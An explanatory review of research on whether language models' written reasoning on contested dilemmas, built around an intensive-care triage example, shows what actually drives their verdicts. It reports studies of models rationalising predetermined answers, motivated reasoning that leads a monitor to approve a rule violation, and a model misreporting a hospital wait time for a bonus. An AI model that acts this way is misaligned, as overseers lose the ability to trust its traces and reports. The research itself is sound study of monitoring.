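# Does a language model's long deliberation on contested societal dilemmas reveal what drives its judgement?

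## What the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. People use these models to draft letters, write software, and get advice on high-stakes questions on which informed people disagree. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes at a length of thousands of words. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or trace for short, and they disagree about how far it shows what produced the answer. The model's verdict is the option it finally chooses or recommends.

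Most experiments on traces use arithmetic, science questions or computer code, where a researcher can look up the correct answer. Contested policy questions have no agreed correct answer, which changes what a reader can learn from a trace.

### From question to verdict

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it, and repeats this with the longer text. It writes the trace this way, and then the verdict. When it writes "yes" or "no", its input is the original question plus every token it has written since, and both can affect the verdict.

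*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes traces prompted by a direct instruction, such as "think step-by-step", from traces that a model learns to produce through reward signals and examples. An instruction works on almost any model and leaves the reasoning in the ordinary reply, where the user can read all of it. Training on rewards gives a model a built-in thinking mode. An early example was OpenAI's o1. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) described the preview versions on release day as trained for chain of thought, with reasoning tokens hidden from the user. Such models write the trace in a separate block before the reply, and the companies that make them often withhold the raw text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, returns at most a summary.

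Wording still matters when a model has a built-in reasoning mode. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* gives the example of appending "Please think hard before responding" to a message. But results from prompting an ordinary model may not hold for a built-in mode, because the training that creates the mode may also change how much the model relies on its reasoning trace.

A token budget is a limit on the length of the trace. For the Claude models that accept one, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* gives a minimum of 1,024 tokens and suggests starting with 16,000 or more for complex tasks. The budget is a target, and the model may stop well short of it. A trace of 32,000 tokens would be over 20,000 English words. Newer models mostly take an effort level instead, such as "low" or "high", and determine the length themselves. *Reasoning*, a page in the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its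 testing software, lists token budgets as deprecated at both Anthropic and Google. It also includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models whose thinking users cannot switch off. Length also varies with the problem, from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. So researchers studying how a long trace affects a verdict can no longer simply set the length on the newest models.

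### The triage case

Suppose a regional health authority expects more critically ill patients next winter than it has intensive-care beds. It asks a language model whether it may ration the beds by expected years of life saved, and it wants a yes or no answer.

One natural reply is that scarce beds should do as much good as possible. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a guide to allocating neurosurgical care, accepts both "most lives" and "most life-years" as readings of that aim, but the two can conflict. Suppose a bed is free for two weeks. It could go to two patients aged eighty, one after the other, who would each live about eight more years, or to one patient aged thirty who needs it for the full two weeks and would live another fifty. Treating the older patients would save more lives, but treating the younger one would save more life-years, fifty rather than sixteen.

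Maximising health is only one starting point. In *Which factors should be included in triage?*, Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020) compare this utilitarian approach with an egalitarian one, which gives equal treatment for equal need, and a prioritarian one, which puts the worst off first. They also asked 763 UK residents to choose between pairs of patients who needed the same ventilator. When life expectancies differed widely, 78 to 83 per cent chose the patient expected to live longer. When one patient was expected to live 15 years and the other 14, 55 per cent preferred to toss a coin. Wilkinson and colleagues don't claim that public opinion settles the question, and they note the worry that counting life expectancy discriminates.

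Official bodies disagree too. According to *Among equity and dignity*, a review of European guidelines from the pandemic, two guidelines counted lives and life-years saved, one allowed for an age threshold, and others rejected age as a criterion. A German provision of December 2022 ruled out rationing by life-years, at least in shortages that an infectious disease had helped to cause. It let doctors consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, and required them to disregard age, disability and frailty. In an order published in November 2025, the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down because the federal government had no power to regulate triage. According to *Germany* (2025), the Library of Congress' summary of the ruling, the court did not examine whether the content of the rule was constitutional.

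So the case is ambiguous, because even people who agree on every fact about the patients can defend opposite answers. It also has a high impact. In simulations with one bed for every two patients, *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* found that a protocol based on age saved 3,419 life-years per thousand patients, compared with 2,681 for Colorado's protocol and 416 for New York's, and that the gains differed between racial groups. *Evaluation of score-based tertiary triage policies during the COVID-19 pandemic* used intensive-care data from a hospital in Augsburg to simulate several policies, and found that survival was among the lowest under the German provision, random allocation, and first come, first served.

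We can test whether more reasoning helps a model with mathematics problems by allowing it more tokens and counting the correct answers. This test doesn't work for the triage case, which has no single correct answer. *MOREBENCH* (2025) is a collection of 1,000 moral scenarios, most of them personal, professional or about the conduct of AI agents. Because such dilemmas allow several defensible conclusions, its scoring criteria, written by experts in moral philosophy, grade the reasoning rather than the choice. If a model answers yes to the health authority after 500 tokens and no after 20,000, the verdicts alone cannot show whether its judgement improved or merely drifted.

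Mistakes in a trace are also less revealing in contested dilemmas than in mathematics. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then continues with the correct value, 13, without comment. The mismatch shows that some computation happened outside the text. An argument about triage contains no such number, so a trace can misrepresent where the verdict came from without making any error that a reader could catch.

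### Two routes to the verdict

The dilemma can affect the verdict directly, through internal computation that favours an answer whatever the trace contains. It can also affect the verdict indirectly, by shaping what the model writes in the trace, which then shapes the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) represents these routes as arrows from prompt to chain of thought to answer, with another arrow directly from prompt to answer. Both routes can be active at once, and there are formulas for estimating how much each contributes.

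A reasoning trace influences the verdict if removing or changing the trace changes the verdict. It discloses what drove the verdict if it names the factors that actually affected it. A trace that does both is faithful. A long deliberation on triage, at several thousand words, will mention age, disability, public trust and almost every other consideration, so a mention alone doesn't count as naming a factor. The text has to present the factor as one that mattered to the verdict.

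Suppose the authority mentions in passing, in its request, that the regional medical director opposes the rule. The four traces below are invented, and all end in the verdict "no".

A faithful trace might read: "Ranking by years saves more life in total. But take two patients equally likely to survive, one with a congenital condition that will shorten her life by twenty years. The rule ranks her last because of her disability. That decides it, so my answer is no." Without this trace, the model answers yes. It also answers yes if the authority promises to leave disability out of its forecasts, while the remark about the director makes no difference. The trace therefore affected the answer, and the factor it names is the one that mattered.

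Something can influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its trace, as in this example: "Doctors in an emergency can't tell eight remaining years from twelve. The rule would rest on guesses, and a guess is a poor reason to refuse someone a bed. No." Here too the model answers yes when the trace is removed. But when the director's remark is left out of the request from the start, the model writes that the forecasts are good enough and answers yes. The remark influenced which argument the model chose, and that argument led to the verdict, but someone reading the trace would learn nothing about the director.

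A trace can also disclose what drove a verdict without influencing it. Suppose a model's trace reads: "The regional medical director opposes the rule. She knows these hospitals, so her view decides it. No." This account is accurate, because the model would have answered yes without the director's remark. But the model still answers no when someone deletes the trace or replaces it with an argument for the rule, so the remark affected the verdict directly, not through the trace.

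Finally, a trace can lack both properties: "Every patient has an equal claim to care, however long they have left to live, and a public authority may not grade its citizens by it. No." Deleting or replacing this text does not change the verdict, but deleting the director's remark changes it to yes. This trace is a rationalisation because it gives reasons for a verdict that something else had already settled.

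A reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether these texts influenced the answer or rationalised it. A model that had decided on "no" as soon as it read about the director could write the same passage about the patient with the congenital condition, word for word, as a rationalisation. Jia and colleagues make the same point about necessity, their counterpart to influence. Transcripts alone cannot establish it, so someone has to alter the trace and check whether the answer changes.

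Definitions of faithfulness in the literature draw different distinctions. *CASE* (2026) has a narrower one, under which a decision process is faithful if the instruction affects the answer only through the trace. The trace about unreliable forecasts could pass that test without mentioning the director, since the director's remark affects the answer only through the text. Jia and colleagues require the trace to be sufficient as well as necessary, meaning that it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, and complete, meaning that the prompt adds almost no further information about the answer once the trace is known. The forecasts trace could meet these conditions too. Disclosure is closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition, under which a faithful account accurately represents the process behind a prediction. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026)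 quotes that definition in a prompt that also warns models against writing what is not their true reasoning and leaving out what was causally important.

### Good arguments and right answers

Barez and colleagues include soundness among their criteria for a faithful trace, meaning that its steps meet proper standards of reasoning. They concede that the requirement is not strict, because a model can itself reason badly. That is a good reason to leave soundness out of the definition. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual traces, also leaves it out. It holds that flawed but genuine reasoning can be faithful, while an explanation composed for a predetermined answer is not. Of the invented traces, the one about equal claims reads best but is a rationalisation. The appeal to the medical director is an accurate report, even though it is the weakest argument.

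A check on the scoring in *MOREBENCH* shows that the quality of moral reasoning reveals little about how the writer arrived at the conclusion. The organisers gave six experts a randomly assigned conclusion for each of 30 scenarios and had them write low-, medium- and high-quality reasoning to support it. Five other experts wrote high-quality reasoning for the opposite conclusions. The two high-quality sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, with no significant difference. These writers were human, but a model can produce fluent moral argument just as freely. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models overwhelmingly use the language of the highest stages of moral development, regardless of size or prompting, and that in some of the models the stated justification did not match the chosen action.

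Faithfulness doesn't make a verdict right, either. Someone who finds rationing by life-years indefensible will agree with the "no" in all four examples, even those where an offhand remark produced it.

An official at the health authority who adopts the "no" because of the argument from equal claims will defend it in public, and perhaps in court, with reasons that played no part in the model's answer. The official also won't know that the model would have said yes to the same request without the director's remark. Barez and colleagues call this problem misplaced trust. They used a language model to classify a sample of recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and it found that 14 of the 35 on medical AI based central claims on the trace being a true account of the model's reasoning.

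## Reasons to expect the deliberation to reveal or to hide the deciding factors

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

The main reason to expect a trace to show what decided a verdict is the models' design. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens, but only the finished token returns to the bottom of the stack. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the stack allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back.

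Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, rest much of their case for monitoring traces on the claim that Transformers must use text as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks. They also expect people to be able to read that text, because models learn to write from human language. They distinguish needing to reason in text from a propensity to think out loud, where a model writes out reasoning it could have done internally. Training could remove that propensity, and so could the model's awareness of being monitored. Even when a model must reason in text, only some of its reasoning is guaranteed to appear there, and the part an overseer most wants to see may stay internal.

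In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure of how much reasoning can stay internal. They treat the model as a circuit of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the operations on the longest path between one readable token and the next. The opaque serial depth is this count for the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. They limit the circuit's size because a giant lookup table could give any answer in very few steps. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest.

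Only operations that must happen one after another add to depth. Adding a thousand numbers takes 999 additions but a depth of ten, because a circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, until one total remains. A Transformer can therefore do a lot of computation for each token, as long as most of it can run in parallel.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different definition and estimates the depth of a standard Transformer as roughly L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17). L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and S is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only one operation per layer, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Among open-source models with a text trace, the paper found none with a depth above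 17,000, and little growth in depth in recent years.

Other designs would weaken the argument. Some experimental models feed their internal states back into themselves without turning them into words, and each step adds the depth of another full pass. GPT-6 Astra may be a partial example. According to Sheffield and colleagues, its traces are substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models, for unclear reasons. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but Sheffield and colleagues think it could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it.

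### What a verdict on triage requires

Some questions about intensive-care beds do seem to need many consecutive steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, if some widely believed conjectures hold, shallow circuits cannot solve certain planning problems in which each action affects what can happen next. Managing beds over a winter has this structure, since Monday's admissions affect how many beds are free on Thursday. If a model worked through the winter week by week to estimate how many life-years the proposed rule would save, it would probably have to write down the bed numbers as it went. These results describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so we cannot use them to work out how many weeks the problem must cover before a particular model needs to write anything down.

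But a model can say yes or no to the rule without making that forecast. Suppose it recognises a hundred considerations in the authority's request and training has given each one a weight. It can multiply all of them by their weights at once, then add the results in pairs over seven rounds, for a total depth of eight. Recognising the considerations takes far more computation than this, but the bound on depth is in the thousands even for the smallest Gemma 3 model. The model could plausibly lean for or against the rule before it writes the first word of its trace, then write thousands of words in support of that leaning. This arithmetic shows only that a verdict could form this way.

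An experiment with a different triage case shows that a model's moral ratings can respond to relevant details without any written reasoning. In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues described a doctor at an urgent-care clinic with ten patients in line. The first in line was never the most seriously ill. The patients' symptoms ranged from low to medium severity in the low-stakes version, and from medium to high in the high-stakes version. Fifty people per version rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to treat someone other than the first patient. Their average was 4.2 in the low-stakes version and 5.4 in the high-stakes version. GPT-4, asked fifty times for a single number, also gave higher ratings when the stakes were higher, rising from 3.4 to 4.8. It still rated treating the first patient as more acceptable, at 6.5 in the high-stakes version, and always named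 that patient when asked whom the doctor should treat first. Mixtral's ratings barely changed, and GPT-3.5 often refused to give a rating.

Wu and colleagues take the human result as evidence that people put more effort into moral judgement when more is at stake, moving from a simple rule to a comparison of outcomes. The severity of the symptoms may also have affected people's ratings directly, without extra effort. GPT-4 wrote no deliberation, so a change in how long it deliberated can't explain its result. These are old models and the case is simpler than a dilemma about regional policy, but the result fits the idea that a leaning can form in the computation behind a single token.

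We can also infer written reasoning from a task's difficulty only if we know that the model succeeded. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) starts from difficult tasks that a model has solved, which implies that the necessary reasoning took place, and then assesses whether a user can follow that reasoning in the trace. A model that skips necessary steps in a hard mathematics problem will usually get the answer wrong, but one that skips the forecast in the triage case still produces a "yes" or a "no" that somebody can defend. So even where a careful judgement would need many steps, the verdict is no evidence that the model took them. Among factual questions, *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found closer agreement between trace and internal activity on hard science questions than on easy ones.

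*MOREBENCH* is more hopeful about moral questions. It suggests that a model has to identify the relevant considerations, weigh them, and reach a coherent conclusion in working memory, so the trace should carry useful information. This argument is most convincing when the model hasn't decided in advance how to weigh the considerations. For example, a model might start by accepting the life-years rule, test it on the patient with the congenital condition, find the result unacceptable, and exclude disability from the forecasts. It might then notice that old age also shortens life expectancy, and have to decide whether to exclude that too. Each step depends on the result of the one before, although the deliberation is entirely about values and the model makes no forecast.

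It would help, then, to know which question the authority is asking. If it wants to know whether the rule would leave fewer people without a bed in February, a good answer depends on a forecast, and a long calculation should be visible in the text. If everyone accepts the forecast and the dispute is over whether disability may count against a patient, a model with a strong trained preference can choose without writing anything first. The actual request combines both questions, so a trace may contain a genuine forecast that had no effect on the verdict because an objection to discrimination had already settled it.

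### Rewards for sounding principled

Training, however, gives a reason to expect a long trace to hide what decided the verdict. Developers reward models for replies that human raters, or models standing in for them, rate highly. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* argues that such ratings favour talk of human rights, universal principles and the avoidance of harm. A model can then learn to use this vocabulary in any moral dilemma, whether or not those principles affect its choice. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism".

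The evidence comes from more than 600 responses to six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a choice about who stays in a lifeboat. Other language models sorted the responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Of the responses, 86 per cent fell into the two highest stages, compared with about 20 per cent for people. The average varied by only a third of a stage between dilemmas. A model trained mainly for coding used a noticeably more limited moral vocabulary, which fits the idea that moral vocabulary comes from training on ratings.

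This is weaker evidence of rationalisation than the label suggests. Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what the ratings reward, so the high scores may be partly circular, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also describes its causal claim as an inference from correlations. A philosopher who argued from rights in all six dilemmas would be placed at the same stage each time, even if rights really did decide her answers. In most of the models, the stage of the argument and the stage of the chosen action were broadly aligned. The gaps were largest in some mid-sized models and smallest in two large ones trained for reasoning.

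It is less certain whether the same pressure reaches the trace of a built-in thinking mode. Korbak and colleagues note that reasoning written in response to a prompt is subject to the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of the reply. A reasoning model's trace can avoid some of this pressure if training rewards only the final answer, and it may then contain things that would lose the model reward if they appeared in its reply. But the same parameters produce both texts, so training the reply to please raters can also change the trace. On contested policy questions, any reward also has to come from somebody's judgement of what the model wrote.

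Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, show more directly how rewards can produce convincing justifications. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, to prefer one side of a choice, such as a smaller payoff now over a larger one later. They then gave it written principles that instructed it to recommend the other side. As training went on, the model disregarded the principles more often, and a second model that rated its reasoning found more signs that the conclusion had been chosen in advance. When the choice was between safe and risky options, models trained to prefer safety gave reasons to set aside principles that favoured risk, and models trained to prefer risk did the reverse.

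The main version of this experiment may have encouraged motivated reasoning, because for these choices the prompt asked the model for its view of the correct answer before it worked through the principles. When Howe and Carroll told the model only to follow the principles, motivated reasoning still usually increased, but less smoothly. In a growing number of cases, a small monitoring model spotted the violation when it saw only the answer, but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. A more capable monitor made this mistake in at most two of about sixty cases.

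None of these choices was a societal dilemma, but the same thing could happen in triage. Suppose training has left a model averse to ranking patients by age, and the authority instructs it to maximise life-years. The model could accept the aim, then conclude that the forecasts are too uncertain to act on. Howe and Carroll point out that a trace can record reasoning accurately and still mislead, if the reasoning was aimed at a particular conclusion. Like the invented trace about unreliable forecasts, such a trace could influence the verdict without disclosing what drove it.

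Outside pressure can enter an argument in much the same way. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) examined 500 traces from cases where models gave in to a misleading nudge, either an appeal to authority or to majority opinion. On moral questions, the nudge had contaminated the reasoning itself in 81.6 per cent of the traces. In 16 per cent, the trace reached the correct conclusion but the final answer followed the nudge. On factual questions, the averages were about 63 and 35 per cent. A reader can catch an answer that contradicts its own trace, but the nudge's influence is much harder to detect when it has shaped the argument from the beginning.

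These moral questions had answers that the researchers could mark as correct. If a nudge can distort the reasoning even there, it should do so more easily in triage, where published guidelines and philosophical articles already supply good arguments for both sides. The medical director's passing remark would only need to make the model slightly more likely to raise one of those arguments.

### What a longer trace makes room for

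A longer trace allows more consecutive steps. At 4,490 consecutive operations per token, the smallest Gemma 3 model could in principle perform about 90 million in sequence over 20,000 tokens, provided that it passes its intermediate results through the text. In the triage case, it could forecast the winter, find that the rule saves few life-years, and drop an argument that had first seemed decisive. It could also test a principle on several kinds of patient and revise it. A model that must answer immediately can do little of this.

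The same length also gives a model room to argue for a conclusion it already favours. Because later tokens can draw on what the layers computed for earlier ones, a leaning that forms when the model reads the director's remark can remain available for thousands of tokens without ever appearing in the text. Each time the model begins a paragraph that could support either side, this leaning may determine which side it supports. The finished text may contain objections, replies and concessions even if the model was heading for "no" from the first line.

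Chance can also affect the verdict. Models usually pick each token with some randomness, so one run may open with the patient who has a congenital condition and another with the number of lives saved. If the opening shapes the rest, the two runs may reach different verdicts even if the model has no hidden leaning. In each run, the trace would influence the verdict and might accurately present the argument that decided it. But an official who saw only one run would mistake a chance result for the model's settled view.

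### How people explain their own judgements

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence of a similar problem in people, who seem to have little or no direct access to their higher-order mental processes. Sometimes they are aware of both an influence and their response but don't know that one affected the other. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause them. A doctor swayed by the director's speech to vote against the life-years rule might therefore sincerely cite fairness, because it is a plausible reason for that vote.

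Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined which mental processes were beyond people's reach. They also reanalysed one of the supporting experiments and found that its subjects had some access to the causes of their judgements. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats the dispute between Nisbett and Wilson and the psychologists Ericsson and Simon as typical of how polarised opinion on introspection had become. Ericsson and Simon defended some verbal reports, particularly those people give while still working on a problem. That distinction matters for the comparison with language models because a model's trace resembles thinking aloud more than it resembles an explanation given afterwards.

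The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that quick intuitions usually produce our moral judgements and that we construct the reasoning afterwards. But if slow reasoning makes a difference, hurrying people should change their judgements. In some of the experiments that Wu and colleagues review, people under time pressure or other mental strain gave less weight to consequences. In others, the strain had no effect or the opposite effect.

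Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people would defend moral positions that they had not taken. Participants filled in a paper survey about general principles and current controversies, and the researchers then used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and people often argued coherently and without reservation for the opposite of their original answer. People can evidently give a good moral argument for an answer that they did not reach through that argument.

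The result doesn't show that people never know their reasons, because nearly a third of the participants caught both reversals, and some of the others may have had no firm opinion. Defending a position may also change what a person thinks. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier studies in which researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen an option they had rejected, and immediately afterwards people liked that option better. So an explanation that played no part in one choice could still affect the next.

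Some of this applies to language models, which can also argue fluently for either side. But the survey participants were explaining answers that were already on paper, so their explanations could not have caused those answers. A model produces its trace before its verdict, so the trace can affect the verdict. Training may also have made the trace useful for reaching an answer without making it a report about mental processes. In that case, the failures that Nisbett and Wilson describe apply more directly to the explanation a model gives when a user asks afterwards why it chose "no".

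People can think silently for an hour, holding intermediate conclusions in mind. A standard Transformer cannot extend a chain of reasoning this way without producing text, so its trace is more likely than human speech to contain the necessary steps, when there are any. Researchers can also restart a model from exactly the same state, delete one remark from the request, such as the director's opinion, and compare the verdicts. They cannot do this with a person, who would remember having already judged the case.

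## Comparing verdicts with and without deliberation

The simplest experiment of this kind varies only how much the model reasons. A researcher gives it the same dilemma with its thinking mode off and then on, or with a small token budget and then a large one, and compares the verdicts. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes.

If a model advises the health authority against rationing by life-years both when it answers at once and after 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the trace didn't alter the verdict. If it supports rationing by life-years when it answers at once but opposes it after reasoning, the arguments in the trace may have changed its answer, but there are other possible explanations. Length could matter by itself, because each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers before it answers, whatever the token is. The instruction to reflect could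 also matter, if the model treats it as a hint that the obvious answer is wrong. Verdicts can also differ by chance between identical runs.

Turning thinking on or off can confound the comparison because it also changes the template, the formatting that surrounds the user's message. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret the words "some" and "or", notes this problem and therefore bases its claims about the amount of reasoning on comparisons that change only the number of thinking tokens. Because a cap on tokens cuts some thoughts off in the middle, the study also lets the models think without a limit, eight times per item, and groups these runs by length.

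Comparing short and long traces across different questions is riskier, because models tend to write more about harder cases. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), models scored worse on the items where they wrote the longest traces, but they also scored worse on those items when they answered without a trace. The relative gap between scores with and without a trace also widened on those items, so difficulty may not fully explain the lower scores.

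### Five models on a hundred scenarios

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models' verdicts on 100 scenarios with thinking off and on. The scenarios include trolley problems, everyday wrongs such as academic cheating, and ten contemporary policy dilemmas, including pandemic triage, predictive policing and geoengineering. Each model judged each scenario three times in each mode, and the majority answer counted as its verdict. The model also labelled its own answer with one of six ethical frameworks, such as utilitarian (judging by outcomes) or deontological (judging by duties and rights).

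| Model | Mean reasoning tokens | Verdict changed, % (95% interval) | Framework changed, % (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1 (0–3) | 9 (4–15) |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6 (2–11) | 11 (5–18) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1 (0–3) | 10 (4–16) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8 (3–14) | 19 (12–27) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9 (4–15) | 15 (8–22) |

In every model, more than 90 per cent of verdicts stayed the same with deliberation. Claude's result is almost no evidence about long deliberation, because it used an average of only 33 tokens, a sentence or two, from a budget of 1,024. Gemini's thinking couldn't be fully turned off, so its comparison is between minimal and low thinking. Models that deliberated at greater length didn't consistently change more verdicts. Gemini wrote six times as much as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer. But the models also differ in training, so the table can't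 isolate the effect of length.

Some of the flips are probably noise. Even with the settings unchanged, a model's three verdicts on the same scenario disagreed in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and the mode. Taking the majority verdict removes part of this variation. A better baseline would compare two batches of three runs, both without thinking, but Madur doesn't report one. Without it, we can't say how much of an 8 or 9 per cent flip rate comes from the reasoning.

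The scenarios on which the models disagreed are more interesting for contested questions. In 21 of the 100, at least one model gave a different verdict from the others with thinking off. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, an average of 5.4 agreed on these scenarios with thinking off and 6.7 with thinking on. Agreement rose in ten scenarios, fell in four and stayed the same in seven. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, rose from 0.08 to 0.23. But the 95 per cent interval for that change runs from −0.05 to 0.36, so the data are compatible with no improvement. Madur calls the result directional and notes that it would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons in the study.

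The comparison also calls for caution because the 21 disputed scenarios were grouped by the models' disagreement in a single round of answers. Some of that disagreement was chance, so a second round would tend to show more agreement even if thinking had no effect. The models began in perfect agreement on the other 79 scenarios, so agreement there could only stay the same or fall. It fell in four scenarios, with one model dissenting in each.

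Only one of the ten contemporary dilemmas, a choice between safety and speed in an AI race, is among the 21. On pandemic triage, all five models gave the same immediate verdict, and they still agreed after thinking. So five models from five companies can agree without deliberating on a question that divides doctors, governments and the public. This fits the idea that a leaning can form before the trace begins. It could also mean that Madur's version of the question was easier than the one facing the health authority, or that similar cases were in the models' training data.

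The best sign that thinking helped comes from ten scenarios that each appeared in three versions, differing in nationality, age, occupation or another characteristic. With thinking off, DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts across the versions of three scenarios, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen did so for two each. With thinking on, each of the three models was inconsistent on one. The trace may have helped these models treat like cases alike, but the difference is only one or two scenarios per model and could be due to chance.

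### When the stated rationale changes and the verdict does not

In all five models, the ethical label changed more often than the verdict. This could be read as rationalisation, with the model keeping its answer and finding different reasons for it. The order of the prompt seems to support that reading. In both modes, the prompt asked for the verdict first, then a confidence rating, then the label, and finally two or three sentences of reasoning, so the label could not have caused the verdict.

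However, several frameworks can support the same answer. A model might oppose the life-years rule because the rule treats disabled patients unequally and also because it expects the rule to reduce public trust in hospitals. The first reason is deontological and the second utilitarian. Because the prompt allowed only one label, a model that gives both reasons some weight may pick different labels on different runs, and neither would be false.

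Chance also affects the labels, which have six possible values and so more ways to change than a yes-or-no verdict. When Madur repeated the same question without changing the reasoning mode, the label varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, compared with 0 to 7 for the verdict. This instability is a good reason not to rely on a model's one-word description of its own ethics, but it doesn't show that deliberation changes the rationale without changing the verdict.

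Madur also compared the labels with the traces by counting words associated with each framework. For DeepSeek and Qwen, whose full traces were available, the most frequent vocabulary matched the label in 92 per cent of cases. For Claude, it matched in 24 per cent, but only 25 of its 286 traces contained any of the listed words, and Anthropic returned something closer to a summary than a full trace. Even a match would prove little about what produced the verdict, because a trace full of the word "duty" followed by the label "deontological" shows only that the model's vocabulary is consistent.

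### Prompts that ask for more reflection

A prompt can also ask for longer reasoning. A small informal experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 compared four prompt styles, which had the model answer immediately, reason step by step, argue against its first intuition as a devil's advocate, or write an argument and challenge it in a second pass. The experiment tested each style with extended thinking off and on, using 100 items from each of three benchmarks: ETHICS, which asks for yes-or-no moral judgements; MoralChoice, which contains dilemmas of varying ambiguity; and MORABLES, which asks for the moral of Aesop's fables. Accuracy and the model's stated confidence both fell as the prompts demanded more reasoning. Turning on extended thinking had a similar effect, most clearly on the fables.

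The prompts may have caused much of this. An earlier, more adversarial wording of the two-pass prompt lowered accuracy on ETHICS to about 30 per cent. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would give about 50 per cent, so the model must have been abandoning correct answers because it was told to look for faults. With softer wording, accuracy was between 60 and 70 per cent. The softer prompt may still push the model to change its answers, since the model is still asked to attack them.

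The experiment measured performance rather than faithfulness. Accuracy could fall because the traces made the answers worse, or because the instruction pushed the model towards a different answer and the trace matched that answer without affecting it. For MoralChoice, where there is no agreed answer against which to measure accuracy, the experiment recorded only confidence.

Bogdan (2026) makes a broader claim about length in *Free Energy Heuristics*, which opens with a hospital that has one ventilator and two patients. The paper suggests that in such a case, a model's position is sometimes less coherent after about fifteen steps of reasoning than after three. Its experiment doesn't test this, because the scored questions leave out the open-ended ethical dilemmas. The 31 uncertain questions are 20 long-range forecasts, nine questions about invented terms or institutions, and two strategy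 problems. The answer scored as correct for these was always "cannot be determined".

Seven models answered these questions either directly or after an instruction to reason. With reasoning, the share of correct answers fell by 17.3 percentage points (95 per cent interval 7.7 to 25.5), but there was no such fall on matched questions with definite answers. The effect was weaker in the two frontier models and absent or reversed in the two weakest. The main comparison pools all instructed lengths from three steps upwards, so it doesn't show that fifteen steps are worse than three. It does suggest that reasoning may lead a model to give a definite answer when it should say that it can't tell. The health authority demanded a yes or no, which rules out "can't tell" as an answer. If it allowed "this can't be settled on the evidence", longer deliberation might make the model less likely to choose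 that answer, but these results don't show that deliberation would make its ethical judgement worse.

### Separating the content from the length

Researchers can test whether the content of a trace matters by comparing it with a filler control, a text of similar length that contains no argument about the decision. Both texts delay the answer and give the model extra computation, so length alone can't explain a difference in the verdicts that follow them.

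*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses such a control to study whether small open models act on their own moral judgement. The scenarios mostly resemble workplace dilemmas. In one, Dana works in a hospital's administration office and must report the average wait in the emergency room. The true figure is 38 minutes, but the hospital gets a bonus if the reported figure is below 30, and three jobs, including Dana's, depend on the bonus. In one call, the model reads about Dana in the third person, reasons freely and judges which option is right. In a separate call, it takes Dana's place and replies with only the letter of an option. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from the research institute Ai2, judged that Dana should report 38 minutes. Acting as Dana, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

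The scenarios were selected because this model's actions in them were mixed or contradicted its judgement. In 19 per cent of them, the model mostly took an option it had judged wrong. In matched versions without the incentive, the figure was 10 per cent, so the incentive does not explain all of the gap between judgement and action. The rest may come from the change of role, or from the model reasoning before it judged but not before it acted. On the subset that allowed a paired comparison, the incentive added about 10 points, with an interval that reaches down to zero. On a finer measure, based on the probability the model gives each option, it added 5.4 points (2.1 to 8.6).

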